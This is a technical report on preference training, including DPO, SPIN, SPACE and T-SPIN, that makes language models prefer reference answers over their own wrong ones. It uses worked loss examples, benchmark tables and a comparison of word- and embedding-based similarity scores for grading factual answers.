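# Training language models to prefer a reference answer over their own wrong answers, and its effect on factual accuracy

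## What the training does and the terms it uses

Training a language model to prefer a reference answer over its own wrong answers is a form of fine-tuning, which means adjusting a model that already works. A researcher asks the model a question that already has a correct answer on file, called the reference answer. When the model's answer disagrees with the reference answer, the training makes the reference answer more probable relative to the model's own. Researchers use the method mostly on factual questions, to reduce the number of false statements a model produces. How much of the effect concerns facts is in dispute, because the reference answers also share a typical length, format and phrasing, which a model can learn from the same training.

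### Probabilities, sampling and supervised fine-tuning

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, define a language model as a probability distribution over text. Given a question, every possible answer has some probability, the false and the nonsensical ones included. The model computes that probability one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). For a question $x$ and an answer $y$ of $m$ tokens, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, write it as

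$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} p(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

where $y_{<j}$ stands for the tokens before the $j$-th. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 thus has a probability of 0.36. Every further token multiplies the total by a number no larger than one, so a long answer usually comes out less probable than a short one with the same content. These products soon become tiny, and papers therefore work with log-probabilities, which add instead of multiplying.

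To produce an answer, the model picks tokens from this distribution. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so it returns the same answer each time. Pure sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so it occasionally picks a very unlikely one. Course slides from the University of Washington compare the greedy sentence "The city of Paris is the capital of France" with the sampled "The city of Paris is accordion Tuesday gravel". Nucleus sampling is a compromise that draws only from the most likely tokens that together make up a fixed share of the probability, such as 90%. The temperature setting makes the distribution flatter or sharper before the draw.

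When a model samples its answers, it can give several different wrong answers to the same question. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

A model first gets its distribution from pretraining, which trains it to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then raises the probability of given answers to given questions. Its loss, the quantity that training minimizes, is the negative log-probability of the given answer, and it is lowest when the model's distribution matches the distribution those answers came from. The loss has no separate term for wrong answers. Because probabilities sum to one, raising the probability of the given answer lowers the total probability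 of all the others, but the model's most common wrong answer may keep most of its probability.

Unlike SFT, preference training gives the model a specific answer to make less likely. Each training example is a preference pair, a question with two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The usual loss for such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which rewards the model for raising the log-probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one. Chen and colleagues turned to preference pairs because two more passes of SFT over the same data improved their model's average benchmark score by no more than 1%.

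### One question through the procedure

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *PASTA*, used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model whose training data end in December 2023, and 128 Japanese news articles from May to July 2024. One article reports on music charts for the week of 19 to 25 April 2024, when the singer Fujii Kaze's songs "Michiteyuku", "Shinunoga E-Wa" and "Matsuri" ranked first, second and third in Thailand. For each article, a second language model that could see the text wrote 50 questions and their answers, which serve as the reference answers.

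Before any preference training, the model went through continued pretraining, which is further next-word training on documents, here 200 paraphrases of each article. It then went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the questions and reference answers. After these stages, Yamamoto and Kawahara asked the model which three Fujii Kaze songs had taken the top places that week. It gave the right titles in the right order for Thailand, but added that "Matsuri" had been number one there for six weeks running. The article contains no such claim, and the model had just ranked "Matsuri" third. A judge, which is a second language model that grades answers, marked the answer incorrect.

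Next, the model answered each of the 6,400 questions in a round by greedy decoding. The researchers labeled its answer as rejected and the reference answer as chosen, then trained the model on these pairs. When asked about the songs again after this stage, the model gave the three titles with their ranks and stopped, and the judge marked the answer correct. The researchers then began a new round with the updated model and new questions. Repeating the process matters because an updated model makes different mistakes, which pairs from an earlier round no longer represent.

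In its general form, the procedure compares the model's own answer with the reference answer before pairing them, and keeps the model's answer as the rejected one only if the two do not match. Yamamoto and Kawahara left this comparison out of PASTA, as Chen and colleagues had in their earlier method, SPIN, so in both methods every answer from the model becomes a rejected answer. In PASTA's first round, the judge had already accepted 38 of 100 sampled answers before the pairing, so many of the rejected answers were presumably true. Yamamoto and Kawahara restored the comparison in a later paper, *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), in which a judge scores each of the model's answers from 0 to 1 for factual agreement with the reference answer, and answers scoring below 0.5 count as wrong. Other similarity scores compare the words of the two answers, or their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent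 meaning).

### The reference answer and the starting model

The word "reference" has two unrelated meanings in this literature. A reference answer is the text that the training treats as correct, also called the gold answer or the ground truth. A "reference model" or "reference policy" is a frozen copy of the model that training starts from. (A policy here is a model seen as a distribution over answers.) This report calls the frozen copy the starting model.

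DPO uses the starting model, called the "reference policy", as a baseline. It measures how far training has moved the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected answers from its value in the starting model. This change is called the margin, and a coefficient in the loss controls how far the new model may drift from the starting model. The starting model works just as well as a baseline even if it is wrong about every question in the set. In PASTA, the starting model is the model after SFT. In Yamamoto and Kawahara's later paper, it is the model after continued pretraining, and it also produces the rejected answers. This makes the two senses of "reference" especially easy to confuse, because the reference policy is the source of the errors.

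The reference answer may itself be false. In their paper on SPIN, Chen and colleagues show a question about how most commuters in Southampton travel. The text they label as ground truth opens with a disclaimer about lacking current data and then names buses. The model's own answer gives percentages: 55% by car, 23% by public transport, 12% by bike and 10% on foot. Those figures look invented, and Chen and colleagues call them potential hallucinations, but they give no evidence for the buses either. The paper describes its reference answers as human, but they come from dialogues generated by OpenAI's models. Training treats the reference answer as correct, which is much safer when someone has derived the answer from a document, as in PASTA, than when it is one chatbot reply among many.

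### False answers and differently worded ones

Kalai and colleagues define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood. Here the term is slightly broader and covers any false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. The claim about the six weeks of "Matsuri" therefore counts as a hallucination even if nobody has checked the old charts.

Factual accuracy is the share of test questions that a model answers correctly, so it depends a good deal on how answers are graded. PASTA's judge accepts a date in another format but counts an omission as an error. In the later paper, on a benchmark of facts that change over time, the judge accepts extra information that does not contradict the expected answer, and marks "I don't know" as incorrect. Kalai and colleagues object to that last rule, which is common, because it makes guessing the best strategy. Under this rule, two models can also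 have the same accuracy but different hallucination rates. If one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 40 falsely, and another answers 60 correctly, 10 falsely and declines 30, they are equally accurate, but the first gives four times as many false answers.

A model's own answer can differ from the reference answer without being false. Yamamoto and Kawahara give an example from a science-fiction story, where a question with four options asks how the last man on Earth feels when he looks at the Chrysler Building in a ruined city. The reference answer and the model's answer both pick option C after a few sentences of reasoning, but the model reasons in different words and also copies out the text of the option. The reference answer is 76 words long and the model's is 116. The judge gave the model's answer a full score of 1.0 for factual agreement. Ordinary training on this pair would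 teach the model to make a correct answer less probable.

The opposite case, a false answer that closely matches the reference, is just as easy to construct from their data. The footballer Brian Kidd played for Manchester United from 1967 to 1974 and for Arsenal from 1974 to 1976. Asked which club he played for in 1975, a model might reproduce the reference sentence word for word except that it names Manchester United, which would have been correct for 1970.

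### Why researchers use the model's own errors

One reason to train this way is that the preference data are easier to collect. Ordinary preference data require a person or a stronger model to read two answers and pick the better one. Given a question and a reference answer, one run of the model produces the rejected answer, and the pair is already labeled. *PretrainRL* (2026), which applies the idea during pretraining, gives this as its reason for choosing DPO, with the known truth as the positive example and sampled answers as the negatives. Chen and colleagues likewise present SPIN as needing no human or AI feedback beyond the original SFT data. Another reason is that ordinary preferences are an unreliable guide to truth. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) describes pairs in which the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is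 factual, and reverses their labels before training.

The other reason for sampling wrong answers from the model is that these are the errors it currently makes, which Yamamoto and Kawahara argue are the ones worth suppressing. The model may almost never generate a falsehood that someone wrote by hand, and users wouldn't notice if training lowered its probability from one in a million to one in a billion. A wrong answer that appears in a third of samples can become much less frequent.

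One drawback is that the chosen answers all come from one source and the rejected answers all come from another, so the two sets differ in many ways besides accuracy.

### Two accounts of what the model learns

On one account, which Yamamoto and Kawahara give for PASTA, the training corrects facts. They claim that a model trained on newer articles still tends to give answers from older data, such as the name of a former president, and that training against those answers suppresses them. Their later paper refines this claim by treating accuracy as the product of two probabilities: that the model's parameters store a fact, and that the model produces a stored fact when asked. A model that stores 80 out of 100 facts and produces three quarters of them answers 60 questions correctly. In their view, continued pretraining mainly affects the first probability and preference training mainly affects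 the second. So even on this favourable account, preference training would bring out facts already in the model more than it would add new ones.

The rival explanation is that the training teaches the model the surface features of reference answers. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) shows, for a simplified model, that DPO begins to learn any surface feature, such as length or politeness, at the first training step if its average differs between chosen and rejected answers. SPIN's own theory also supports this explanation. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, SPIN training stops changing the model only when the model's answers follow the same distribution as the reference answers, which covers phrasing as well as content.

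The question about Fujii Kaze fits both accounts. The correct answer after preference training is almost exactly the first sentence of the incorrect answer before that training, which already included all three titles. The training may have lowered the probability of an invented claim, or it may only have taught the model to stop sooner, as the reference answers do, which removed the invented claim along with everything else after the first sentence. Stopping sooner would still reduce the number of falsehoods, since a shorter answer has less room for them, but it wouldn't help when the first sentence is wrong.

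The accounts differ on pairs where both answers are true, like the one about the Chrysler Building. If the training works through facts, the model learns nothing from such pairs, and its accuracy should depend on how many of its rejected answers are false. If the training works through style, such pairs change the model as much as any other pair does.

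## The loss that prefers the reference answer to the model's own

The DPO loss has no term for truth. The model in training and the starting model each assign a log-probability to the reference answer and to the model's own answer, and the loss uses these four numbers and nothing else. A pair with two true answers therefore goes through the same arithmetic as a pair with one true answer and one false one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed the loss for pairs of answers that people had compared. Here the reference answer $y^+$ takes the place of the answer that people preferred, and the own answer $y^-$ takes the place of the other. For a question $x$ the loss is

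$$L = -\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \log\frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_0(y^- \mid x)}$$

where $p_\theta$ is the model in training and $p_0$ the starting model. The fraction with $y^+$ gives the factor by which training has changed the probability of the reference answer, and the fraction with $y^-$ gives the same for the own answer. The difference between their logarithms is the margin, $m$. The constant $\beta$ is positive and often set to 0.1. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Before the first training step the two models are identical, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.693, whatever its answers contain. As the margin grows, the loss falls towards zero.

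The gradient gives the direction in which training changes the model's parameters:

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big]$$

Each training step moves against the gradient, which raises the log-probability of the reference answer and lowers that of the model's own answer. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ weights each pair's gradient. It starts at 0.5 for every pair, approaches 1 if the margin becomes strongly negative, and approaches 0 as the margin becomes large and positive. The weight depends only on the margin, so a model answer that gets a date wrong by one day starts with the same weight as one that names the wrong country.

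### A worked example

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the starting model gives the reference answer a log-probability of -20 and its own answer -5. The reference answer then has a probability of about two in a billion, and the model's own answer about 0.7%. These numbers are hypothetical, but the model's own answer is normally the more probable one because the model generated it. The table shows three possible results of training.

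| | Reference answer | Own answer | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | -20 | -5 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Reference up, own down | -19 | -8 | 4 | 0.513 |
| Both down | -22 | -12 | 5 | 0.474 |
| Both up | -14 | -4 | 5 | 0.474 |

When the reference answer's log-probability rises by 1 and that of the model's own answer falls by 3, the margin is 4. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives 0.4, $\sigma(0.4)$ is 0.599, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that, 0.513. When both fall, by 2 and by 7, the margin is 5 and the loss is lower, at 0.474. Yet the reference answer is now about 7 times less probable than before training, and the model's own answer is still about 22,000 times more probable than the reference. Researchers call this fall in the probability of the chosen answer, here the reference, likelihood displacement. It can happen because the same parameters produce both probabilities,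 so a step that lowers one may also lower the other. The last row also has a loss of 0.474, although the wrong answer is now almost three times as probable as before training.

The loss falls whenever the margin grows, even if the reference answer doesn't become more probable or the model's own answer doesn't become less probable. The reference answer also doesn't have to become more probable than the model's own, which in this example would take a margin above 15 and a loss below 0.201. This threshold differs for each pair because it equals the gap between the two answers in the starting model, and the loss doesn't use it.

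The loss also has no separate term for any third answer. In the row where the reference answer becomes more likely, the probability of the model's own answer drops from 0.67% to 0.03%, while that of the reference answer rises only from about two to just under six in a billion. Nearly all of the lost probability went to other answers. Some of these may state the correct fact in other words, and others may be new errors. A falling loss is weak evidence of better accuracy, so researchers have to sample answers from the trained model and grade them.

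### Where the loss comes from and what beta controls

DPO grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older method with two stages. In the first stage, researchers train a separate reward model to give an answer a score $r(x,y)$ that predicts which answers people prefer. In the second, they adjust the language model to earn high scores without moving far from the starting model:

$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0)$$

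The KL divergence is the average of $\log (p/p_0)$ over the model's answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. According to Rafailov and colleagues, this penalty is meant to keep the model's answers close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and to stop the model from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

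The best possible model under this objective has a known form:

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

It takes the starting model's probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that they sum to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the equation for the reward:

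$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

They then used the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula in which the probability that someone prefers one option to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between the options' rewards. Both answers to a question share the same $Z(x)$, so it cancels in the subtraction. Replacing $p^*$ with the trainable model leaves $\sigma(\beta m)$, and the DPO loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. In the worked example, a margin of 4 corresponds to a 60% chance that the reference answer is preferred.

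The shortcut means that training needs fewer models in memory. In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) count four for the older method and two for DPO. They also write that DPO is more sensitive to noisy pairs, does worse on questions unlike those in the training data, and compares whole answers, so one mistake in a long answer penalizes the correct parts too. In the question about Fujii Kaze's songs, the rejected answer contained three correct titles and one invented claim, and the loss lowered the probability of the entire text.

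A small $\beta$ allows the model to move far from its starting point. In the formula for the best model, an advantage of 0.5 in reward multiplies an answer's probability relative to the other answer's by about 148 when $\beta$ is 0.1, but by only 1.6 when $\beta$ is 1. A small $\beta$ also makes a pair's weight in the gradient fall more slowly as the margin grows. In the worked example, the reference answer becomes as probable as the model's own at a margin of 15. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the weight there is still 0.18, so the pair continues to change the model. With $\beta$ at 1, the weight is below 0.02 by a margin of 4, so training on that pair almost stops long before the two answers are equally probable.

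This derivation does not match training on reference answers. In ordinary preference data, the same answer sometimes wins and sometimes loses because people disagree, so the best margin is finite. When the model's answer differs from the reference answer, the reference always wins. The loss then keeps falling as the margin grows, and no value of $\beta$ gives it a minimum. The main limits on the drift are then the learning rate and the number of training steps, along with the fading weight.

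### Supervised fine-tuning and unlikelihood training

SFT on the same reference answers minimizes only $-\log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$. In the worked example, this loss starts at 20, falls to 19 when the reference answer becomes more likely, and rises to 22 when both answers become less likely, even though the DPO loss is lowest in that case.

DPO usually follows SFT. Rafailov and colleagues start from an SFT model if one exists. Otherwise, they first run SFT on the chosen answers, because those answers may be very unlike what the starting model would write. In their test on summaries of Reddit posts, using the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, further SFT on the preferred summaries brought no significant improvement. After DPO, GPT-4 as judge preferred the model's summary to the human-written one about 61% of the time. That 2023 experiment measured which summary a judge preferred, so it has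 little bearing on factual accuracy.

Unlikelihood training also uses both answers, and lowers the probability of the bad one directly. In the version that Rafailov and colleagues tested, the loss is

$$L = -\log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x) + \alpha \log p_\theta(y^- \mid x)$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If $\alpha$ is 1, the loss in the worked example goes from 15 to 11 when the reference answer rises and to 10 when both answers fall, so it ranks those two results as DPO does. The difference is that this loss has no floor. A log-probability can fall forever, and lowering the own answer from -12 to -100 would reduce the loss by another 88, although no user would ever notice. The bracket in the DPO gradient is the same as in this one, but the weight in front of it shrinks as the margin grows. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, the model could degenerate. Chen and colleagues had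 the same worry when they designed SPIN, and rejected a linear loss because continued training would drive its value for the own answers to minus infinity.

### Self-play fine-tuning

SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), the 2024 method that uses every answer from the model as a rejected answer without checking whether it is correct, applies this kind of loss in rounds. The chosen answers come from an SFT dataset. At the start of each round, SPIN freezes a copy of the current model. This copy serves as the starting model in the loss and generates the new rejected answers.

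Chen and colleagues derive the method from a two-player game rather than from human preferences. One player tries to tell dataset answers from generated ones, and the other tries to generate answers that pass for dataset answers. Both players are the same model at successive rounds. With a logistic loss, this gives the DPO loss above.

The experiments started with Zephyr-7B, which had already gone through SFT, and used 50,000 questions from its SFT data. Over four rounds, the model's average on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16. Giving the starting model another pass of SFT over the full dataset lowered its average to 57.23. When training continued on the first round's pairs, the average levelled off below what the second round achieved with freshly generated answers, which supports the idea that the rejected answers need to come from the current model.

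The individual benchmarks are more informative about factual accuracy. The model's score rose from 43.73 to 54.90 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and from 26.76 to 38.97 on GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics test. Its score fell slightly, from 60.92 to 59.99, on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many academic subjects. So the model became better at avoiding common misconceptions, but the MMLU result is no evidence that it knew more.

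Two of the paper's examples show different results. One question asked whether two addresses in Bonn were the same place. The original model wrongly answered yes. After one round of training it gave the same answer and invented details about a relocated institute, but after two rounds it correctly answered no. Another question asked about economic growth in the English town of Horsham. The reference answer disclaims access to current data and suggests official sources. After three rounds the model opened with a similar disclaimer but still cited growth figures of 2.3% and 2.8% from a 2019 report by the accountancy firm PwC. Chen and colleagues do not check these figures.

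### Why the signal vanishes

As the model's answers get closer to the reference answers, SPIN has less to learn from. If the two texts in a pair are identical, both fractions in the margin are equal for every possible model, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.693. The bracket in the gradient subtracts a quantity from itself, so the pair has no effect on training. This is common with short factual answers, where a correct model may reproduce the reference answer word for word.

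Longer answers seldom match the reference exactly, but the training signal can still average out to zero. At the start of a round, every margin is 0, so every pair has a weight of 0.5. If generated and reference answers follow the same distribution, any given text is chosen as often as it is rejected, and the updates that raise and lower its probability cancel. Chen and colleagues prove that SPIN stops at this point because the current model already minimizes the loss.

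Chen and colleagues also derive how much one round would change the model if training found the exact minimum of the loss. The new model multiplies each answer's old probability by $r^{1/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's frequency among the reference answers divided by its old probability. With $\beta$ at 1, the result is the distribution of reference answers. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an answer twice as frequent among the reference answers as in the model's output gets a factor of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ before rescaling, which far overshoots the reference distribution. With $\beta$ at 5.0, the factor is only 1.15. They used 0.1 for the first three rounds and raised it to 5.0 for the last, when they judged the model close to convergence.

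### SPACE and the triplet method

SPIN was less stable in later experiments than the original ones had suggested. In *SPACE*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran it for five rounds on Mistral-7B, the model from which Zephyr-7B derives. The average over ten benchmarks peaked in the third round and then fell, and the GSM8K score varied between 32.85 and 40.26 from one round to the next. During the first round, as in the worked example, the margin widened while the reference answers lost probability, because the model's own answers lost it faster.

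Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to the vanishing signal. They argue that once the two answers coincide, every model is an optimal solution, so training can drift. This holds exactly when the texts are identical. It is less convincing for long answers that only follow the same distribution, because the proof by Chen and colleagues implies that the loss still rises if the model moves away from that distribution. Settings may also matter. The last round of the original SPIN experiments, which used the higher $\beta$ and a lower learning rate, improved the score by 0.19 points, while the same round in the rerun lowered it.

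SPACE replaces the margin with two separate terms. Write $a$ for the change in the reference answer's log-probability since the start of the round, and $b$ for the change in the own answer's. With one generated answer per reference answer, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma(a) - \log \sigma(-b)$$

In the worked example, the loss is 1.386 before training and 0.362 when the reference answer gains 1 and the model's own answer loses 3. When both fall, it is 2.128, which is higher than before training, because a drop in the own answer's probability can no longer make up for a drop in the reference answer's. If the two texts are identical, $a$ equals $b$ and the loss is lowest when both are 0, so such a pair now discourages the model from changing that text's probability instead of having no effect.

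With this loss, reference answers became more probable during training, and the average score across ten benchmarks rose in every round, from 48.42 to 52.43. Having the model generate three or seven answers of its own per question helped in the first round but made no difference by the third, and training took two to four times as long.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) raise a further objection to SPIN in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*. The loss measures how much each answer's probability has changed since the start of the round, but the model generates text according to the probabilities themselves. In nearly half of the pairs in SPIN's second round on Zephyr-7B, the reference answer had a larger gain in probability than the model's own answer but was still less likely.

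Their method, T-SPIN, drops the starting model from the loss and adds a third answer, $y_0$, which the original model wrote before any self-play:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\log p_\theta(y^+) - \log p_\theta(y^-)\big) - w \log \sigma\big(\log p_\theta(y^-) - \log p_\theta(y_0)\big)$$

The weight $w$ is 0 in the first round, when $y^-$ and $y_0$ come from the same model, and 0.1 afterwards. The part with $y^+$ directly compares the probabilities of the reference answer and the model's own answer. In the worked example it is about 15 before training and stays large until the reference answer becomes more probable than the model's own. It is still lower when both answers fall in probability (10) than when the reference answer rises (11). T-SPIN therefore pushes the reference answer to overtake the model's own but doesn't penalize a fall in the reference answer's probability, whereas SPACE penalizes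 that fall but doesn't require the reference answer to overtake.

T-SPIN's changes have drawbacks for factual training. Without a starting model to cancel out the effect of length on probability, a long reference answer begins at a disadvantage, whatever its content. The part with $y_0$ also assumes that a later answer from the model is better than its original one, so it favours the error when the original answer was right and the later one is wrong.

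The table shows the average scores from the three papers. The papers use different models and benchmarks, so only rows with the same model and benchmark set are comparable.

| | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN, original experiment (Zephyr-7B, 6 benchmarks) | 58.14 | 60.80 | 62.12 | 62.97 | 63.16 | – |
| SPIN, rerun (Mistral-7B, 10 benchmarks) | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
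| SPACE (Mistral-7B, same 10) | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |
| SPIN, rerun (Zephyr-7B, another 10) | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| T-SPIN (Zephyr-7B, same 10) | 38.56 | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |

SFT on all 200,000 examples brought Zephyr-7B to 42.01 on the T-SPIN benchmarks, and SFT on the 50,000 examples that T-SPIN used brought it to 40.65. When Wang and colleagues removed the third answer from T-SPIN but still left out the starting model, the final average was 41.79, between SPIN's 40.62 and the full method's 43.47. Adding the third answer and leaving out the starting model therefore both appear to help.

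Most of the improvement lies outside factual knowledge. Nearly nine tenths of T-SPIN's total gain comes from GSM8K and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as those on format and length. Its IFEval score rose from 2.76 to 31.08, while its MMLU score rose only from 56.90 to 57.68. TruthfulQA is not among the ten benchmarks. SPACE raised TruthfulQA from 42.62 to 51.86, but MMLU only from 57.86 to 58.50. The clearest benefit for knowledge is that T-SPIN avoided the loss seen with SPIN, which left the same Zephyr-7B model at 53.59 on MMLU after five rounds.

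## Scoring an answer's similarity to the reference by words and embeddings

Researchers need a similarity score to keep a model's correct answers out of the rejected set, which SPIN does not try to do. The simplest scores compare the words in the model's answer with those in the reference.

### Counting shared words

Exact match is 1 if the answer and the reference are the same string, usually after lowercasing both and removing punctuation, and 0 otherwise. A false answer scores 1 only if the reference is also false, but nearly every true answer that uses different words from the reference scores 0.

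Token F1 gives partial credit. Precision is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the answer, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the reference is "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in 1969". The false answer "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in 1968" matches seven of the reference's eight words, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.875. The true answer "It was 1969" matches only one, so its precision is 1/3, recall is 1/8 and F1 is 0.18. The year is the only word that answers the question, but it has the same weight as "the". Token F1 also ignores word order, so "Brazil beat Germany 7–1" gets a perfect score against "Germany beat Brazil 7–1".

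ROUGE is a family of overlap measures for summaries. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 count shared words and shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The football answer scores only 0.5 on ROUGE-L, but the two Apollo answers score the same as they do on token F1.

BLEU comes from machine translation and compares sequences of one to four words:

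$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \times (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the answer's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference. For an answer of $c$ words and a reference of $r$ words, the brevity penalty BP is 1 if $c > r$ and $e^{1-r/c}$ otherwise. The answer with 1968 has shares of 7/8, 6/7, 5/6 and 4/5, which gives a BLEU of 0.84. "It was 1969" has no two-word sequence in common with the reference, so its BLEU is 0. Some programs use smoothing to avoid such zeros, but the brevity penalty alone would still keep the score below 0.19.

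A stricter variant counts only the words most likely to carry facts. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) extract the proper nouns and numbers from both texts and call the F1 on those words Anchor F1. In the Apollo reference, the extracted words are "Apollo", "11", "Moon" and "1969".

| Score against the reference | "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in 1968" (false) | "It was 1969" (true) |
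|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Token F1 and ROUGE-L | 0.875 | 0.18 |
| BLEU | 0.84 | 0 |
| Anchor F1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Answer contains "1969" | 1 if yes: 0 | 1 if yes: 1 |

If researchers treat any answer with a token F1 below 0.5 as wrong, the answer with 1968 passes as correct and produces no preference pair. "It was 1969" becomes a rejected answer, with the reference as the chosen one, and training makes a true answer less probable. A threshold of 0.9 would reject both answers, and no threshold can reject only the false one, because it has the higher score. The result is worse if researchers pair the model's two answers and mark the higher-scoring one as chosen, since training then teaches the model to prefer 1968 over 1969.

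Exact match correctly rejects the false answer but also rejects the true one. Anchor F1 narrows the gap between their scores, but the false answer still scores higher. Shortening the reference to "1969" and checking whether the answer contains it gives the right result for both, although this test would also accept "It was 1968, not 1969".

### Embeddings and entailment

BERTScore replaces identical words with similar ones. A language model such as BERT turns each token into a vector that depends on the surrounding text. BERTScore then finds, for every token in one text, the most similar token in the other. For a reference answer $y^+$ and an answer $y$, recall is

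$$R = \frac{1}{|y^+|}\sum_{j \in y^+}\max_{i \in y}\; v_i \cdot u_j$$

where $u_j$ and $v_i$ are the vectors of reference and answer tokens, scaled to length one. Precision averages over the answer's tokens instead, and F1 combines the two. The benefit is that paraphrases can match. *WRDScore* (2024) illustrates this with two names from computer programs, "calculateTotalAmount" and "computeAggregateValue", which have no word in common but match part by part.

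BERTScore therefore helps with a true answer such as "The lunar module touched down in 1969". It does little to penalise the wrong answer that gives 1968, because the other seven words still match and neighbouring years tend to have similar vectors. The correct answer "It was 1969" still scores low, since most words of the reference have no close counterpart in it.

A method that needs less compute turns each whole answer into one vector and takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) scores preference data this way, comparing each response with one that GPT-4o wrote. The cosine is useful for judging whether two answers are about the same thing, but a wrong date usually changes it very little.

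Entailment models can, in principle, correct the Apollo error. Given two texts, such a model estimates whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The reference contradicts the answer with 1968, however many words they share. The model can also recognize that "It was 1969" follows from the reference, provided it receives the question, because the sentence alone doesn't state what happened that year.

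Entailment models typically err by penalizing true additions. If an answer dates the landing to 20 July 1969, it counts as unsupported because the day doesn't follow from the reference. The models also make plain mistakes. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) reports that early versions that took a whole document and its summary at once often did badly. Later ones improved by splitting the document into segments, but even the best automatic measures still have trouble with subtle inconsistencies.

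### Summarization models that ranked their own outputs

In 2022, before DPO existed, two groups of researchers had summarization models write several candidate summaries of a text, ranked them by similarity to a reference summary, and trained the models to give higher-ranked candidates a higher probability. Both summaries in each comparison came from the model.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *BRIO*, began by testing BART, a model that had already gone through SFT on news summaries. BART wrote two summaries of an article, and they checked whether it gave the higher probability to the summary with the higher ROUGE score. It did so 54.8% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. They blame SFT, which gives the model no information about which of two summaries is better when neither is the reference. Their loss supplies that information:

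$$L = \sum_{i}\sum_{j>i} \max\big(0,\; f(S_j) - f(S_i) + (j-i)\lambda\big)$$

The summaries $S_1, S_2, \ldots$ are in order of ROUGE score, best first. The function $f$ is a summary's length-corrected log-probability, and $\lambda$ sets how far $f$ for the better summary must exceed $f$ for the worse one. Once the gap is that large, the loss for the pair is zero and training on it stops, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Liu and colleagues also kept the SFT loss on the reference summary, because a model trained on the ranking alone could no longer write summaries.

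After BRIO training, the model ranked 79.6% of the pairs correctly. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, its score rose from 44.29 to 47.78 on ROUGE-1, the measure also used to rank the training summaries.

SLiC, short for sequence likelihood calibration, uses a similar loss. Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, scored candidates with a relative of BERTScore that uses vectors from the model being trained and compares spans of up to eight tokens. They did this partly to avoid training on the measure later used to evaluate the model. On four summarization datasets, this score improved the average ROUGE of a model with about 500 million parameters by 3.20%, nearly as much as the 3.26% from scoring with ROUGE itself. Vectors that ignored the surrounding text improved it by only 1.64%.

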